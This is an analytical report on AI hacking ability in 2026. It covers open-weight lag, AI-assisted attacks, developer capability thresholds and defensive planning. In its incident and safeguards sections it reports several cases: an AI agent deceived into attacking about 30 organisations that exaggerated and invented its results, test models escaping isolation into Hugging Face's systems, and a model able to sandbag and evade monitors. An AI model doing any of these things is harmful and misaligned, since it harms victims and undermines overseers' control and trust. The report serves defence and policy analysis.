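The largest jump in cyber tests came in April 2026, and the NCSC dates a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The attacks probably reflect older abilities, because attackers that autumn relied heavily on cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of those were still well short of the April level. The five-month gap therefore probably doesn't show how long attackers need to make use of a new ability. The lead time, meaning the time between the first sign of an ability and its use by attackers at scale, depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up and how soon attackers then use them.

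### How far open-weight models trail

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor users, block requests and ban people. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and ten runs on The Last Ones, then matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results. The table adds a comparison from December.

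| Open-weight model | Tests | Closest closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Newer ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

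The headline range applies to the best open-weight model at the time. DeepSeek's delay on the simulated network was longer, though AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on.

The delay before open-weight models catch up can shrink even if they come no closer in ability. If the length of task that the best models can do doubles every eight months, a model eight months behind can do tasks half as long. If that length doubles every 4.7 months, a model 5.5 months behind can do tasks only 44 percent as long. Faster progress by the best models could therefore explain all of the drop in the delay.

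In July AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By December one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had done so, at least on simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Mythos 5 dates from June, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished the Doing Life range in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, which is too little data to rank them. Neither model solved Zero Energy.

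Moonshot said it had reduced the model's offensive abilities before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The model still refused none of AISI's tasks. Perhaps the cuts affected skills that the ranges don't need, or perhaps the model would have done even better without the cuts.

Price also affects who can use these models. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for a lower success rate. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Kang and colleagues' experiments with MiMo suggest such effort can help a lot.

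### Why Kimi K3 lagged more on exploits

The delay also depends on the skill. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, in July. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished one run in ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven. On ExploitBench, it took full control in none of the 41 cases, compared with an average of 20 for the strongest models.

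Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on the network, one more than Claude Opus 4.6 had managed, which put it about five months behind, an ordinary lag. Its lag on full exploits is harder to measure. Mythos Preview had taken full control in 21 cases in April, so Kimi K3 is at least three months behind, but because it scored zero, the lag could be much longer. Partial credit does show some progress, with Kimi K3 scoring 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scoring 24. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, but that doesn't establish that it has caught up at building exploits.

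The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) may explain the lag. That would make sense if closed models gave outsiders few working exploits to copy, because their developers restrict requests for them.

For an attacker, the practical gap may be smaller than the gap in these scores. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. An ordinary criminal could therefore use Kimi K3's full abilities, but would have to get around the protections on a stronger closed model. The results are also preliminary, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

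### More flaws found, but no matching rise in exploitation

The first large change outside the laboratories after April was that software makers found more flaws. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations rose to 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. The true figures are probably higher, because vulnerabilities take time to enter the public record.

Spending on the search also rose, through Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme, so the count can't show how much of the increase came from better models. If organisations spent 3.6 times as much and each flaw cost the same to find, the count would reach its May level without better models. If they spent only twice as much, the cost per flaw would have to fall by about 45 percent to reach that level.

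It also isn't a count of harm, since the organisations mostly found flaws to fix them, and the number of fixes kept growing. On November 3rd the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in single updates and the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

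One likely reason is that the strongest model went to defenders first. But a published fix can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, attackers now begin scanning for a newly announced vulnerability within minutes. An organisation that takes weeks to install updates could be in more danger after a fix comes out than before anyone had found the flaw.

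### What the attacks can show about AI

The first well-documented AI-run hacking campaign came before any of the 2026 jumps. Anthropic detected it in September 2025 and disclosed it in November. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state convinced the company's coding agent that it was doing defensive testing, and used it to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the model's reports because it exaggerated and invented results.

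The evidence for AI's role is unusually strong here because Anthropic could observe its own model at work. AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but that figure doesn't measure its share of the harm. The group's tools were mostly unsophisticated and open source, and nobody knows how many of the targets the group would have broken into without AI.

Other evidence from this period mostly concerns people using AI as an assistant. CSIS describes how one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. The operator still directed every stage, and got from the model's first refusal to a live attack in only 40 minutes. CSIS also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89 percent from 2024 to 2025. Some of these attackers might have carried out the same attacks without AI, so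 the figure doesn't measure how many attacks AI caused.

An accident in July 2026 showed that newer models' skills also work outside simulations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence of ability against a real target, but because no criminal was involved, it can't show how soon attackers would use that ability.

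Evidence of wider use by attackers came in the autumn. On November 24th, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a language model carry out much of an intrusion by itself. Security professionals originally designed such tools to test their own defences. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to free frameworks combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed models. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

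The NCSC handles incidents directly, so it is in a good position to recognise these tools. But it did not say how many attacks there were, and investigators who have just learned to recognise a tool will find more cases of it even if its use stays constant. The NCSC's statement also seems to conflict with the report three weeks earlier that exploitation had not risen. Most likely, the earlier report was about the large number of newly found vulnerabilities, while the autumn's attackers used older and simpler weaknesses.

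Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least eight times as many per day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total doesn't separate those from the rest. A single break-in at a supplier could also lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of attacks may have risen less than the number of reports.

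The American warning followed on December 5th. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement to "at least October 2026". "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI and doesn't mean that the attackers had a superhuman system. The FBI lists signs of AI use, including very fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests. These signs suggest AI but don't prove it, because ordinary automation is also fast.

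Much of the warning concerns Artex, an open-source framework that appeared in July. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), attackers were misusing it by August, though people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The code-sharing site GitHub removed Artex on October 8th, but one search of the internet up to late November found 8,427 exposed control panels for it, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so the total reflects interest in the tool rather than the number of attackers.

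The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA, America's cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Officials attributed most of the recent technology failures that disrupted American services to technical faults, so those failures should not be counted as evidence of AI attacks.

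Japan's figures show a rise, and the British and American agencies identify AI in attacks, so it is likely that AI-assisted attacks increased sharply in the autumn of 2026. But the figures don't establish what caused the rise, and the agencies don't measure it, so this evidence can't be used to estimate how much of the total harm AI caused.

### Whether ability is what holds attackers back

CSIS argues that the hacking ability of frontier models matters less than the attention it gets would suggest. In 2025, 82 percent of the intrusions in data it cites used no malicious software, and weaknesses in how organisations check identity played a part in almost 90 percent of the cases that Palo Alto Networks investigated. An attacker with a stolen password has little need for a new exploit. If one break-in in five depended on building an exploit, a model that doubled the number of those break-ins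 would raise the total by only 20 percent.

On this view, attackers' own skills and motives also limit the harm. CSIS finds that unskilled criminals often can't recognise mistakes in the code AI gives them, while for the most capable states AI mainly refines what they could already do. Groups in the middle benefit most, because they know enough to check the output but used to lack the staff to work at scale. NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

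Even if automation gives attackers no new skill, it can increase the damage they do by removing the limit on their time. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that work which once needed teams of experienced people can now run continuously and in parallel. Suppose a criminal group has time for 20 attempts a year and succeeds in 10 percent of them, which gives it two break-ins. If software makes 400 attempts and succeeds in only 2 percent, the group gets eight. If every break-in is equally harmful, the group does four times as much damage, even though each attempt is one-fifth as likely to succeed. Attempts are also cheap, with Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks in AISI's simulations costing about $42 each.

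The autumn's attacks support this reply. The NCSC saw a marked rise in attacks, even though it said the frameworks' tools gave attackers no capability beyond what a typical attacker already had. The autumn's attacks also weaken CSIS's conclusion from earlier in 2026 that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational", although people were still choosing the targets.

But CSIS is right that ordinary weaknesses determine who gets hurt. The NCSC believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and that the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. After breaking in, attackers also need time to find something worth stealing and turn it into money. AI can sort stolen data, as it did in the 2025 espionage campaign, but negotiating a ransom or laundering the proceeds may still require people. Total harm could therefore grow more slowly than the number of break-ins.

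If lack of time was the main limit on attackers, harm should rise once cheap models can work through familiar weaknesses unattended, even in a month when frontier test scores don't change. A jump in exploit-building ability would matter most against well-run organisations, which have already fixed the familiar weaknesses.

### An estimate of the lead time

For attacks on weakly defended networks, a rough estimate comes from adding two periods:

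lead time = open-weight delay + time until attackers use the model widely

The first delay is 4 to 7 months. The history of Artex suggests that the second is 1 to 3 months. Artex appeared in July, and attackers were misusing it by August. The NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise from September, and the FBI dates the campaigns to at least October. Together, the two delays come to 5 to 10 months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so attackers would be using the ability it showed on Zero Energy at scale between about February and July 2027. This is consistent with an NCSC judgement, cited by AISI, that open-weight models are likely to match today's best closed models in 2027.

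The lead time could be shorter than the lower end of the estimate. The 2025 espionage group used a commercial model, so it didn't have to wait for an open-weight one. Attackers who buy resold access don't have to wait either. For these attackers, the lead time could be a few weeks or less. The period of 1 to 3 months comes from the spread of one new tool, but attackers who already have a framework may also be able to switch to a better model within days of its release.

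The upper end is just as uncertain, particularly for exploit-building. Eight months after Mythos Preview, public warnings still described attacks on familiar weaknesses. Attackers may not have a model that can reliably build difficult exploits, or may not need one. They may also be using one undetected, since agencies learn most easily about conspicuous attacks.

Even noisy attacks take time to recognise. The FBI issued its first alert about Artex on November 13th, about three months after the earliest misuse it had identified. If a similar delay applied to the next ability, attackers could be using it widely for months before a public warning confirmed it. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that frontier models can complete would meanwhile grow two- to fourfold over a lead time of 5 to 10 months.

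## How AI developers set thresholds and safety margins

A developer can delay or restrict a model only while the weights are on its own servers, so it needs to recognise a dangerous ability before release. The largest developers have therefore published safety policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has committed to add safeguards or restrict release. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that every member has published such a policy and names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It adds that cyber thresholds are hard to set and to test.

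Models keep improving between tests. Developers can allow for this by setting an early-warning level below the threshold and testing often enough that no model gets from one to the other unnoticed. The distance between the two levels is the safety margin. Developers can calculate how wide it should be if ability rises steadily, but if ability jumps, they have to guess how big the largest jump might be.

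### What the three policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must secure a High model before deploying it, and a Critical model also needs stronger safeguards during development. A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

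When this version came out in April 2025, a critique called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the High level was vague and the Critical level was set extremely high. It also objected that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automated their work. That objection was fair, since the operator who used AI to break into nine Mexican agencies personally directed every stage.

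Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to a system of early warnings and margins. Its cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", covers models that help with high-impact attacks so much that they add expected harm "at severe scale". A lower alert threshold is meant to show that a model may reach the main one before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind tests each new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if their abilities have grown materially. It sets no fixed interval between tests, but says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small.

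Two older models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold but not the main one, according to a Google document quoted by ConductAtlas. The alert seems to have come early, because Gemini 3 Pro finished none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. But the alert no longer shows how close the latest model is to the main threshold once several models in a row have set it off.

If a model reaches Cyber uplift level 1, Google DeepMind recommends protecting the model's weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Before releasing the model externally, the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument may take into account whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public, so a strong open-weight release by a competitor could lower the safeguards Google DeepMind requires of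 itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8th, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could commit serious sabotage, and one for automated research. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. A leap in hacking ability alone would not trigger that analysis.

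Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability, and it restricted Mythos Preview even though no threshold required it to. But outsiders can't check such decisions against a written rule. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's earlier policies committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped this unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

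| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) | 3.4 (July 2026) |
| Cyber thresholds | High and Critical | Cyber uplift level 1, with an alert threshold below it | None |
| Required at the threshold | High: safeguards before release. Critical: also during development | Protection of the weights, and a safety case before external release | Nothing specific to hacking |

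### Why Anthropic gave up a fixed margin

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required the company to test its models every three months and leave a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" below each threshold. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods used, so tripling both counts as a ninefold increase.

The arrangement lasted about a year. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes to the policy that one round of tests finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because staff had been putting the frequency of tests ahead of their quality to meet the shorter one. A rushed test can miss an ability that the model already has, but a longer interval gives the model more time to gain a new one between tests.

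Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer at the same time, because it could not make "confident buffer predictions" with its methods. Experiments on forecasting support that judgement. A fine-tuning method that Snell and colleagues published that year could predict when an ability would appear at most 4.3 times ahead in compute. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later. The old buffer would also have been hard to apply to hacking today, because it did not account for gains from a larger token budget.

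### How wide a margin would have to be

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, then between two tests *m* months apart it grows by a factor of

2^(*m*/*d*)

AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months means growth of 1.6 times in three months and 2.4 times in six. A jump like that of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI put seven months ahead of its trend, would multiply this by a further 2^(7/4.7), or 2.8. The table also includes AISI's older doubling time of eight months and the 2.9 months implied by its tests with larger token budgets.

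| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | 6 months plus a 2.8-fold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 4.7 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 6.8 times |
| 2.9 months | 2.0 times | 4.2 times | 11.8 times |

These figures are only illustrative. The doubling times come from AISI's tasks, but the size of the jump comes from Epoch AI's index, which measures something different. Also, none of the three developers defines its thresholds by task length.

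Suppose a developer considered AI dangerous once it could carry out attacks that take an expert 40 hours. If ability doubled every 4.7 months and the developer tested every six months, it would need to set its early-warning level at about 17 hours, or about six hours to allow for a jump as well. If building safeguards after the warning took another three months, the margin needed for steady progress alone would rise from 2.4 times to 2^(9/4.7), or about 3.8 times.

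Wide margins have a drawback too. A margin of 6.8 times equals 13 months of steady progress, so without a jump, a developer that tested every six months would get its warning 7 to 13 months before it was needed. If its warnings kept coming that early, it would be tempted to raise the warning level, as Google DeepMind's policy allows if a model is still far from the threshold.

Testing more often helps developers catch steady growth in hacking ability, but it doesn't help much with sudden jumps. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and let its staff use Mythos Preview widely from 24 February. The odds of success on ExploitGym were 14 times as high for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, although the version of Mythos Preview in the published tests may have been stronger than the one staff first used. A developer that tested every three months could have found nothing alarming in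 one round and a model far over its threshold in the next.

A safety margin calculated as a multiple of a model's score also works only if that score is above zero, and before Mythos Preview, models had almost never taken full control on ExploitBench. A developer could instead set its warning level at an earlier stage of the attack, but on ExploitBench, results on the earlier stages did not indicate when a model would complete the last one.

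### From High to Critical in about six months

OpenAI's ratings show how quickly successive models can move through a system with only two levels. GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a set of capture-the-flag tasks in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. It first treated a model as High in February 2026.

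On August 7th OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, met the Critical threshold. On September 1st it concluded that the model did, making GPT-6 Astra the first model rated Critical, and it released the model two days later. GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating when it launched in November.

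About six months passed between the first High model and the first one that might be Critical. That is only a rough measure of the distance between the two levels, because the February model may have been well above the lower one. Still, a level that had sounded extremely high in April 2025 may have been reached only 16 months later.

The evidence for the rating came largely from experts, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored the maximum on the public version of ExploitBench. OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark from 20 recent vulnerabilities, and during that test the model found and exploited two more that nobody had known about. Experts also had the model attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

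Two systems are fewer than the "many" in OpenAI's definition, so the company still had to use its judgement. Constantin reports that AISI later supported that judgement, saying its own results on Zero Energy were consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful requests more often, initially gave only selected testers access to its strongest hacking abilities, and extended its monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping with attacks, the model refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of getting help at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers, programs that look for misuse, and applies stricter limits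 to suspicious accounts.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also mistakenly slow or stop legitimate users' long tasks, including some unrelated to security.

### When tests can't rule an ability out

Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks an ability. But a model rarely fails a saturated test, and AISI's longest tasks were saturated for Mythos Preview. Even ten failures in ten attempts at a hard test don't rule the ability out, because a model that succeeds 26 percent of the time would fail all ten about one time in 20.

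Poor elicitation can use up the whole margin. AISI's estimate of the best models' 80 percent time horizon was seven times as long with its larger token budget, which exceeds the 6.8-fold margin for six months of growth plus a jump. Google DeepMind says in its policy that it tries to give models suitable tools and enough computing power in its tests, but recognises that others may put far more effort into drawing out an ability than its testers do.

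A model could also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, but only when the company pushed it to do badly and evade monitoring. This is not evidence that the model has underperformed in real tests, but it weakens any argument that a model must be safe because it scored badly.

Developers have responded by shifting the burden of proof. Since 2024 Anthropic has required positive evidence that a model is far enough below a threshold, instead of assuming this until a test shows otherwise. OpenAI went further in August by introducing the stricter controls while still unsure of GPT-6 Astra's rating. It stopped any internal work with the model that didn't meet the new security requirements. More than three weeks later, fuller tests confirmed that the model was Critical.

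This kind of precaution makes sense when missing a dangerous ability would do much more harm than a false alarm. If going without needed safeguards would do 20 times as much harm as adding unnecessary ones, a developer should add them once the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds about 5 percent, assuming the safeguards would work. Nobody knows the real ratio, but developers can measure at least some of the downsides of safeguards. A delay of a few weeks and some frustrated customers are minor harms compared with releasing a model that can break into well-protected systems for anyone who asks.

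But the rule becomes less useful as models improve, because if testers can't rule out dangerous abilities in any new model, every model gets the same rating. Anthropic came close to this with its threshold for automated research. In February 2026 it wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult", and decided to assess the risk of sabotage for every model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5.

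OpenAI has a similar problem because its framework has no level above Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating as GPT-6 Astra, although it solved Zero Energy almost three times as fast. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the framework. A new version could add higher levels, or it could replace levels with requirements for all strong models.

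### Models at work before the tests are finished

Most thresholds control release, but a model can do damage before it is released. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while they were being tested for hacking ability on ExploitGym, so the test itself created the danger. One of the models was unreleased. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened.

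OpenAI believes that the safeguards it already applied to its products would have prevented the incident. If so, its customers were using the models under stricter safeguards than its own researchers. The company later recreated the situation with decoy targets and the hardest tasks from ExploitGym. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

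OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed: a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, stronger barriers between its test environments and the internet, and monitoring of all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

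OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so a response within an hour could interrupt a similar attack well before the end. That depends on the monitors detecting the attack, and in OpenAI's tests GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded them when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI now also requires each model to pass an alignment test, which checks whether it stays within its instructions, before staff can use it.

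Google DeepMind's cyber threshold covers less of this risk. The company must protect the weights of a model that reaches the threshold, but the safeguards against misuse apply only to external release, because it considers background checks and access limits sufficient against its own staff. Those measures address misuse by staff, but no member of staff had asked for the break-in at Hugging Face. Google DeepMind has a separate level, for stealth and awareness of surroundings, that deals with models acting on their own. A model reaches that level if the company "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control, and the company then assesses the risk of internal use as well.

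None of these rules can ensure that developers always test an ability before a model can use it, because models gain abilities during training and often practise with real tools as they do. Developers can run quick tests on early checkpoints, but the model may improve afterwards, as AISI found when a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored higher than an earlier one. A developer that expects sudden gains therefore has to isolate and monitor the training run before any test result justifies the expense.

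## Preparing defences when the date is uncertain

Organisations that run computer networks get less warning than AI developers because they don't see new models in training. Some of their defences also take years to build. They can safely wait for a test to show a new hacking ability before building a defence only if building it takes less time than attackers take to start using the ability at scale.

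### Comparing build time with lead time

Let *L* be the lead time, counted from the first sign of an ability, and *B* the time a defence takes to build. The latest safe start, in months after the first sign, is

*L* − *B*

If the answer is negative, the defender has to start before anyone has seen the ability. The table uses the rough lead time of 5 to 10 months for attacks on weakly defended networks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and the build time for patching adds two weeks for users to install the patch. The other build times are assumptions for a medium-sized organisation, and real projects vary a lot.

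| Defence | Build time | Latest start if *L* is 5 months | Latest start if *L* is 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a flaw in an internet-facing system | 1 month | 4 months after the first sign | 9 months after |
| Separating a network into zones | 12 months | 7 months before | 2 months before |
| Replacing old industrial equipment | 36 months | 31 months before | 26 months before |

These figures make patching look less urgent than it is. *L* measures how long attackers take to adopt a new ability, but once they have it, they can exploit each new flaw much sooner. Software makers usually publish the details of a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. A company that takes 60 days to install a patch would leave its systems open for 15 days after anyone could read how the flaw works. Attackers can often work that out earlier from the patch itself.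 Companies therefore need to have a fast patching process in place before the ability spreads, because setting up automatic updates, a way to test patches and a rota of on-call staff takes longer than installing any single patch.

Separating a network into zones means putting barriers between groups of machines so that an intruder on an office computer can't reach the payroll system or the factory floor. If this takes a year, a company that waits for the first sign will finish too late even with the longest lead time in the range, so a more precise estimate wouldn't change its decision.

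No test result could give an operator enough notice to replace industrial equipment, because the work would have to start 26 to 31 months before the first sign. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models could then complete only tasks 45 to 100 times shorter than at the first sign. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A three-year replacement that began in December 2026 would finish about a year after that two-year period ends. The operator therefore also needs a stopgap, such as cutting the old equipment off from the internet.

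### Which defences depend on a forecast

The exact date of an advance in AI hacking matters little for a defence that is cheap to start early. Suppose a company would spend an extra $50,000 to divide its network into separate zones a year sooner, a break-in would cost it $5 million, and the zones would halve that cost. Starting early saves money on average if the chance of a break-in during that year is above 2 percent (50,000 / 2,500,000). Many companies could estimate that chance from their experience with ordinary criminals, without forecasting AI progress.

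Reducing the number of systems that outsiders can reach also helps no matter when AI hacking ability improves, because it protects against unknown flaws as well as known ones. Suppose each internet-facing system has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw that attackers can use. A company with 50 such systems has a 64 percent chance of at least one way in, and a company with ten has an 18 percent chance. If better models raise the chance per system to 6 percent, the figures become 95 and 46 percent. Cutting the number of systems from 50 to ten lowers the risk by 45 to 50 percentage points in both cases.

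Software makers can do something similar by removing features that attackers could reach. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude for this on 25 open-source projects. It quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake: "Attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works." Strict login checks, tested backups and a rehearsed recovery plan are also worth having whatever the date, because they limit the damage from any break-in.

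Other defences are too disruptive to keep up permanently. If taking an ordering system offline costs a company $20,000 a day and a break-in through it would cost $5 million, disconnecting it is worthwhile only while the chance of a break-in is above 0.4 percent a day, which compounds to about 77 percent over a year. The company should therefore disconnect the system only in an emergency, and decide beforehand what counts as one. An emergency patch team falls in between, because a company can train it cheaply in advance and call on it at nights and weekends only when there is a specific reason.

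### Defences that take years to build

Some defences remove whole classes of flaw. About two-thirds of the roughly 95 flaws with public catalogue entries on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) are memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside the memory meant for it. Programming languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. Memory errors may make up a smaller share of all flaws, because they often crash a program, which makes them easy for an AI model to confirm. Rewriting old software in a safer language can take years and introduce new mistakes.

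A machine-checked proof covers every permitted input, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Developers state a property precisely, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", and prove that it holds. A small checking program then verifies each step of the proof.

Such proofs used to need years of expert work. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. This is good evidence that proofs are starting to take much less work. But the progress is smaller than the number of libraries suggests, because many of the properties are probably far narrower than those proved for seL4. For example, one result shows that certain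 single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Faster proofs could let defenders start later. If verifying an important library took four months instead of several years, its developers could begin after the first sign of a new ability and still finish within the shortest estimated lead time. Users would then have to install the verified version, and the proof would not protect them against a stolen password.

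### Giving defenders the strongest model first

A developer can also give defenders more time by letting them use a model before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, whose partners use the model to search the software they build or maintain for vulnerabilities. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026). By late May there were about 50 partners. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

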